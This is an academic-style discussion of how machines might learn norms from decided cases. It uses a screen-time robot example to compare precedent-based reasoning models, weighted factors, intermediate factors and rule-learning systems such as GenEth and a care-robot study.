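Weights give an answer in nearly every case, including those that precedents leave open, but the earlier decisions may not support that answer over its opposite. For example, in the decisions on Monday and Wednesday, the parent ranked finished homework above a late hour, and a used-up allowance of two hours above finished homework. Both sets of weights in the table fit those decisions and the reasons given for them.

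| Factor | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Homework finished | 3 | 3 |
| Chores done | 1 | 2 |
| Close to bedtime | 2 | 1 |
| Two hours already used | 4 | 4 |

On the next evening the chores are done, the homework is not, and it is close to bedtime. The first set of weights gives "refuse", by 2 to 1, and the second gives "allow", by 2 to 1. The parent has never compared chores with bedtime, so nothing in the record favours either answer. A program that estimates weights will still choose one set and give a definite answer, while the reason model leaves the case open.

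Weights that fit every precedent can differ from the precedents only in open cases, where the precedents don't force an outcome. This is because a set of weights that gives the right answer in a precedent also gives that answer in any case with at least as much support for it and no more opposition. In practice, the weights may not fit every precedent, because the algorithm looks for the set that fits the most cases and may get a few wrong. The weights can then contradict a decision that a person made deliberately, which the algorithm treats as noise.

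As with the relabelled COMPAS data, decisions can be consistent even when no additive weights fit them. A parent might allow screen time when the homework is finished but bedtime is close, and also when the chores are done but the two hours are used up. The same parent might refuse when all four factors are present, because a tired child who has already had two hours is hard to put to bed. Alcaraz and colleagues' model could handle this by letting one consideration strengthen another, but someone would have to add that connection in advance.

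These differences matter more for defending a decision to the person it affects than for predicting it. Weights or similarity are reasonable ways to predict what a parent or a court will decide, and the driving study suggests that such predictions can be very accurate. When a precedent forces a refusal, the decision-maker can defend it by pointing to the earlier case and the equal treatment it requires, but a refusal based on weights depends on estimates that nobody endorsed.

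A household robot could use both. It could act on its own when the precedents force an outcome, and use estimated weights to suggest an answer when they do not. If the parent accepts the suggestion and gives a reason, the decision becomes a precedent like any other. But a busy parent might accept whatever the robot suggests, and the case base would then slowly fill with the robot's guesses.

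## What is learned, and what must be supplied, when norms come from cases

On Thursday the screen-time robot refuses without asking, because on Wednesday the parent refused when the child had already had two hours. The robot seems to have learned a norm, yet nobody gave it a rule. Examples like this suggest an argument that machines can learn norms without rules:

1. People give the machine only decided cases.
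2. The machine goes on to decide new cases correctly.
3. It neither stores nor consults a general rule.

If all this were true of a machine, it would have learned a norm from decisions alone. The systems researchers have built only partly fit this description.

### What people supply besides cases

The robot has a list of six factors and their polarities before the parent decides anything. Other methods need different inputs, but in all of them somebody chooses the features.

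| Method | Who chooses the features | Who determines which way they count | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason model | People | People | A reason for each decision |
| AF-CBA | Whoever compiled the data | Experts, or a program that estimates it from the labels | A list of permitted compensations |
| AA-CBR | Whoever compiled the data | Nobody | A default outcome |
| Baum and colleagues' agent | The designers of the simulation | A moral judge, through feedback | Training in the tasks themselves |

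Choosing features is already a normative decision. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, point out that factors are usually more abstract than the facts, so whoever picks them also picks a level of abstraction. The factor "homework finished" treats a page of sums the same as an essay, and careful work the same as a rushed job. A parent who thinks either difference matters cannot teach it to the robot through decisions, because the case base cannot record it.

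Somebody must also judge whether a factor applies, such as whether twenty to eight is "close to bedtime" when bedtime is at eight. *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, argues that people use measured quantities, such as the time, to decide which factors a case has, and that precedents then constrain decisions through the factors alone. On that view, much of the judgement comes before any precedent applies.

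A list of factors is not a list of rules, as a defender of the argument could reply, but each factor's polarity is still a general norm. Kevin Ashley, one of HYPO's designers, wrote in a passage quoted in Wijnand van Woerkom's 2025 doctoral thesis, also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, that factors strengthen or weaken an argument for a conclusion, whereas rules state necessary or sufficient conditions for it. Finished homework alone does not settle whether the child gets screen time, but its polarity commits the household to counting it in the child's favour every evening. The robot starts with six such norms, which philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that they lend an action some support without settling whether it is right.

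We can estimate how much these six norms contribute. Six factors make 64 situations, and if nothing connected the answers, there would be 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, ways to answer "allow" or "refuse" in all of them. Fixed polarities rule out every way in which a child loses screen time because the case for it became stronger, which leaves 7,828,354. Picking one of the 2⁶⁴ takes 64 yes-or-no answers, while picking one of the 7,828,354 takes about 23 if each answer could halve the number remaining. By this measure, the polarities provide as much information as about 41 yes-or-no answers, and the parent's decisions must provide the rest.

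The claim that people supply only cases is more plausible when a program estimates the polarities from the cases' labels, as Peters and colleagues do with logistic regression. But this requires hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, which a household doesn't have, and the estimates reflect any prejudice in the labels.

AA-CBR works even without polarities, though as a result it cannot reason a fortiori. Prakken and Ratsma mention a test on the mushroom data in which a neural network first reduced the number of features. AA-CBR then classified the mushrooms better than a neural network and a decision tree, although other classifiers label all these mushrooms correctly.

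### Features that do not always count the same way

Giving each feature one polarity assumes that it has one. Prakken and Ratsma's exception is blood pressure, where both extremes suggest disease.

Suppose higher readings count in favour of "disease", and a patient with a reading of 80 is ill. As a precedent, this patient forces "disease" for everyone with a reading of 80 or more who is otherwise similar, including healthy people at 120. Reversing the polarity, so that lower readings count in favour of "disease", creates the same problem in the other direction, because an ill patient at 180 then forces "disease" for everyone below 180.

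The usual remedy is to replace the feature with two others, such as the distance above 120 and the distance below it. A reading of 80 becomes 0 above and 40 below, while 180 becomes 60 above and 0 below. Higher values of either feature favour "disease", and neither patient's case now constrains the decision for a person at 120. But whoever makes this change must already know that 120 is roughly normal, which is a large part of what was supposed to be learned from the cases.

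The same factor can also favour opposite outcomes in different cases. A sleeping sibling counts against screen time because of the noise, but if the child has headphones, a film may be the quietest activity available, and the sleeping sibling then counts in favour. If the factor is classed as counting against screen time, the reason model cannot record a decision to allow screen time *because* the sibling is asleep, since a reason may contain only factors that favour the outcome.

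Moral particularists expect such reversals. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, holds that a feature that is a reason for something in one situation may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if the observer has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the object's red appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

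A generalist would answer that the factor was badly described, because the objection to screen time was the noise, and noise near a sleeping child is always bad. A particularist could reply that noise would be welcome if the sibling had to wake up soon. The household can accommodate such exceptions by splitting factors, for instance into "sibling asleep, no headphones" and "sibling asleep, headphones on". Each new factor then has a fixed polarity unless someone finds another exception.

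The more freely splitting lets features interact, the less a machine can infer from one decision. If every complete situation became its own factor, the model could represent any pattern of decisions, but a precedent would force an outcome only when exactly the same situation recurred.

The reason model is partly consistent with particularism. It assigns no fixed weights to reasons, but it assumes that each reason has a fixed polarity, meaning that it always favours the same side. Its power to generalise depends on this assumption. A narrow domain may need only a few refinements before its polarities are stable. But reversals also arise outside philosophy, even in the rules of a pensioners' benefit, where distance from the hospital counted in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients.

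The theorem by Liu and colleagues requires only that additional support for an outcome never counts against it, and many non-linear classifiers satisfy this. The limitation is therefore narrower than the one suggested in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, which links the independence of factors to a doubt about whether AF-CBA suits non-linear classifiers.

### Reasoning in steps

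Some context-dependence can be represented without changing a factor's polarity if factors can bear on the outcome in steps. In another of Canavotto and Horty's ice cream examples, Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. Jo reasons that Emma behaved at home because she tidied her room, and that she behaved at school because she handed in her homework. Jo allows ice cream because Emma behaved at home.

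The homework only stops the inattention from counting against Emma. It is not a reason for ice cream here, since parents expect it anyway. Canavotto and Horty call such a consideration an *enabler*, a term they trace to Dancy.

A flat model loses this information. It records that folded clothes outweigh inattention, so Max, who folded his clothes but was inattentive and did not hand in homework, must get ice cream too. When the model includes the steps, Max counts as having misbehaved at school and Emma does not, so Jack may refuse him. Canavotto and Horty report another fix, by Trevor Bench-Capon, that adds the homework to the reason in the flat model. This also lets Jack refuse, but it records the homework as something that earns ice cream.

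Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, accepts that intermediate factors help explain decisions but argues that they should not constrain them. One of his reasons is that builders of legal AI systems invented these factors to describe how judges reason, and judges do not recognise them as law. Canavotto and Horty leave the legal question to lawyers, but reply that basic factors depend on agreement just as much, and that families broadly agree that making the bed is part of tidying a room. The intermediate factor also explains why folded clothes and a made bed can replace each other in an argument.

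Bench-Capon's other objection is harder to answer. In the first ice cream example, Jo's ruling for Emma, who had been inattentive, also decided the case of Max, who had interrupted his teacher. But interrupting a teacher may be much worse than not paying attention, and Jo never considered it.

Prakken and van Woerkom respond by giving intermediate features degrees. Suppose Emma's folded clothes score 2 for behaviour at home, and her behaviour at school, which included a lapse of attention, scores 3. Jo's decision then forces ice cream for any child who scores at least 2 at home and at least 3 at school. (The names here follow Canavotto and Horty, while Prakken and van Woerkom use Bench-Capon's version of the story, which swaps the children.)

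Max scores 3 at home for making his bed. Nobody has scored his behaviour at school, so the model checks whether the precedent guarantees him at least 3. It would if he had done no worse than Emma on homework, attention and interruptions. But he interrupted the teacher and she did not, so Jack may refuse him ice cream. If inattention had been Max's only misbehaviour at school, the precedent would require Jack to give him ice cream. A flat model would leave that case open because Max did not fold his clothes. Degrees therefore let precedents settle many of the extra cases that intermediate factors settle, without assuming that all misbehaviour is equally bad.

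Intermediate steps let each decision apply to more cases, but they also require people to supply more. Someone has to state that making the bed bears on tidiness and that tidiness bears on behaviour at home, and now also that a made bed is worth more than folded clothes. Precedents can settle some of these matters, as when a parent rules that a child has behaved well enough, but people must first supply the links.

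People also do not have to settle every step in every case. In an example from Van Woerkom's thesis, a judge decides on bail by considering the risk of reoffending, past appearances at trial and ties to the community. The risk depends in turn on things like a criminal record and education. If the defendant has missed earlier trials and has no local ties, the judge may refuse bail without assessing the risk, and the record of the case should then leave the risk open. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) develops four models that allow such gaps, for factors and for dimensions, with and without steps. It proves that adding precedents or facts never removes a constraint, so a precedent that binds a machine on an incomplete record still binds it when the missing facts are added.

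### Letting a language model find the factors

A language model can help describe cases. Peters and colleagues summarise a system by Fungwacharakorn and co-authors that applies AA-CBR to cases nobody has broken down into factors. Agents built on language models extract the factors and judge whether one case covers another, while AA-CBR's rules of attack still determine the outcome. The owner of the case base does not have to process every case in advance or disclose more than necessary. As the number of features in a case grew, the system did better than a language model given the whole problem in a single prompt.

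This reduces the work for people, but the factors still come from whatever the language model learned in training, not from decided cases. What the model learned is harder to inspect than a written list. A parent can object to an entry on a list, but it takes much more effort to notice that a language model routinely overlooks a consideration.

Small errors also add up across factors. If a language model judged each factor correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would describe a six-factor case perfectly 74 per cent of the time and a 20-factor case only 36 per cent of the time. Many of these errors would not change the outcome. In the incomplete cases that Odekerken and colleagues study, each dimension has a set of possible values instead of one. If a language model's judgment of a factor was uncertain, it could leave both values in the set, and the system could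 ask a person only when the choice between them would affect the outcome.

### Correct by whose standard

When the robot refuses on Thursday, its answer is correct in the sense that it agrees with the parent's earlier decisions. The models test only whether decisions are consistent with each other, so any of them could still be wrong.

The definitions treat the two outcomes symmetrically. If we swap the outcomes throughout a case base and reverse the polarity of every factor, each precedent forces the opposite of what it forced before, and the case base remains as consistent as it was. A household where finished homework counts against screen time can therefore be as coherent as any other. Only the polarities, which people supplied, rule it out.

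The experiments use the same standard. The study of Dutch driving licences counted an answer as correct if it matched the medical expert's decision, and Dargasz checked whether the agent's reasons matched those of its judge. Neither result could show that the expert or the judge was right.

For some norms, being correct may only mean following past decisions consistently. Within reason, the right bedtime is whatever the parents decide. If they have the authority to set the rules of the house, a robot that follows their decisions consistently gets the rules right. Fitness to drive is different, because a driver who cannot see the road is dangerous whatever the expert wrote. The claim that the machine decides correctly is therefore much stronger for norms that the deciders create than for norms that they try to apply.

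Precedents decide only some new cases. In the driving study, they alone decided fewer than half of the test cases. When an outcome is forced, it follows logically from a precedent, the polarities and the requirement of consistency. Working out these consequences still seems to count as learning, since a parent who rules on one evening rarely thinks of the seven other situations that the ruling settles. But the robot learns nothing about situations that the parent's decisions leave open.

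### When a case base amounts to a list of rules

Suppose a case base is consistent and, under the result model, forces an outcome in every possible situation. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, at least one classifier satisfies all the case base's constraints and never switches away from an outcome because support for it grew. Only one such classifier exists, since the precedents settle every situation. It is a *monotone function*, and anyone can write it out as a list of rules.

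Take the parent with strict priorities, who ranks homework first, then bedtime, the chores, the two hours, the weekend and the sleeping sibling. Suppose this parent also refuses when no factor is present, so that all 64 situations have an answer. The whole case base then comes to this:

- Allow screen time if the homework is finished.
- Allow it if the chores are done and it is not close to bedtime.
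- Allow it if it is the weekend, it is not close to bedtime and the child has not yet had two hours.
- Otherwise refuse.

Each of the first three rules comes from a single decision. The rule applies when all the favourable factors in that decision are present and there are no opposing factors beyond those in that decision. For example, the second rule comes from an evening when the chores were done, the two hours were used up and the sibling was asleep, but bedtime was still far off.

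The same method works for an incomplete case base. It produces one list of rules for "allow" and another for "refuse", and the robot has to ask when neither list covers a case. Long before Liu and colleagues proved their theorem, Bench-Capon showed in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* that a domain of decided cases can be represented as a partial ordering of rules if factors are independent and simply present or absent. Horty's proof that his account permits the same decisions as Raz's rule-based one also supports this connection between cases and rules.

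#### How many questions it takes

Six well-chosen decisions were nearly enough to teach the robot the strict parent's priorities, but choosing them required knowing those priorities beforehand. A robot that starts without this knowledge may need many more. The mathematician Georges Hansel proved in 1966 how many yes-or-no answers the best possible strategy needs in the worst case. For n factors with known polarities, the number is

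> C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down.

| Factors | Possible situations | Answers needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 462 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 352,716 |

Without polarities, no answer would imply any other, and the robot would have to ask about every situation.

Six factors can require 35 answers. For example, a parent might allow screen time exactly when the child has at least four of six points, with one point for each favourable factor that is present and one for each opposing factor that is absent. The child has exactly four points in 15 situations and exactly three in 20. In any one of these 35, the parent could have given the opposite answer without contradicting any of the other answers, so the robot cannot infer it from them and has to ask about all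 35.

Hansel also showed that 35 answers are always enough. His method sorts the 64 situations into 20 chains, each of which runs from less to more favourable, one factor at a time. Along a chain, the parent's answer can change at most once. If the robot works through the chains from shortest to longest, earlier answers leave at most two situations undecided in each. Five chains contain one situation and need at most one question each, and the other 15 need at most two each, so the total is at most 5 + 30 = 35.

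Asking for reasons does not lower this worst case. In Liu and colleagues' translation, an explained decision has the same effect as an unexplained one in a smaller situation, so each of the 35 still needs its own precedent. But the parent could have stated the policy in one sentence, "allow it if at least four of the six points are in the child's favour". Teaching by cases is an inefficient way to pass on a rule that the teacher already knows. It makes more sense when people can judge particular evenings but cannot state their policy, and when most possible situations never arise.

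#### Whether the machine uses the rules

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still deny that the machine works by rules. Having the same content as a list of rules doesn't require storing or consulting the list, just as a thermostat behaves in accordance with the laws of physics without storing them.

The reply needs more than that analogy, because a list of rules that always gave the same answers as the case base would be just as good in practice. The two can give different answers when something changes. Suppose the family adds a seventh factor, that the child is ill, which counts against screen time. The rule "allow screen time if the homework is finished" still gives an ill child screen time until somebody rewrites it. The precedent behind the rule does not force that outcome, because the child was not ill in that case, so the robot asks.

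Somebody could add this caution to the rule with the words "unless there is a consideration against it that was absent when the parent decided". But the rule would then refer back to the parent's decision, so the robot would have to keep the decision to apply the rule. The robot would also need to keep past decisions in case a parent withdraws a ruling, since a list of rules alone does not show which rules depended on that ruling.

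A partial and revisable case base differs from a set of rules in how the machine responds to change, not in its everyday decisions. The machine always relies on general principles, which require it to keep its decisions consistent and to count each factor as favoring only one side. But nobody has to write a rule that states when a child may have screen time.

### Systems that write the rules down

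Other researchers also start from cases but want to derive a rule from them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two approaches to learning norms. An implicit approach typically infers a reward function that reflects the norms, usually from examples of behaviour. An explicit approach tries to learn a representation of the norms themselves, either from instructions or from watching people follow them. A machine can then also use this representation for planning or logical reasoning. A case base fits neither description well, since it records decisions explicitly but does not state the norms behind them.

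GenEth, the Andersons' system, derives explicit principles from experts' verdicts. It describes a dilemma by how far each of two possible actions satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting a person's autonomy. It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique for finding general statements that fit a set of examples, to search for a principle that agrees with all the verdicts. The principle is a list of alternatives, each of which sets minimum differences between the two actions in how well they satisfy those duties. Its form resembles the rule list for screen time, but GenEth also gives answers to dilemmas that the experts' verdicts leave open.

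*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) applies the same technique to Hal, an imaginary robot in a care home. A resident, Carla, asks Hal to take some insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal has not met this situation before and consults Robin, its ethical teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. From six labelled examples, three of them unethical, the program derives the rule that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic, which makes Hal cautious when it lacks information. From another six examples, Hal learns that a resident who has tested positive for COVID-19 should not go out. When Sara, another resident, later asks for help getting to the gym, Hal remembers her positive test, refuses and explains why.

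Hal's teachers also supply a lot. For the insulin rule, the program's settings allow it to consider only one substantive condition, whether the person is known not to be diabetic. Hal learns from the six examples which way that condition counts, information the screen-time robot needs in advance, but it does not discover which facts are relevant.

An explicit rule is easier to criticise than a case base, because people can read it and see what it permits. Dyoub and colleagues give this as a reason for their approach, along with the fact that it needs few examples. But a program may generalise too far. Suppose Dave is not diabetic but keeps insulin for his wife, who is. Hal's rule does not classify taking it as unethical. Now suppose Hal relied instead on a precedent in which Robin let him take insulin. If the list of factors included "somebody else needs it", Hal would ask Robin again, because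 that factor was absent from the earlier case. If the list did not include it, the precedent would permit the same mistake.

Dyoub and colleagues illustrate their method with these two stories but do not test it on real decisions. They want future robots to learn individual patients' preferences and check whether those preferences are ethical before acting on them. A record of a patient's requests does not show whether they are ethical, so the robot would need an ethical standard from another source.
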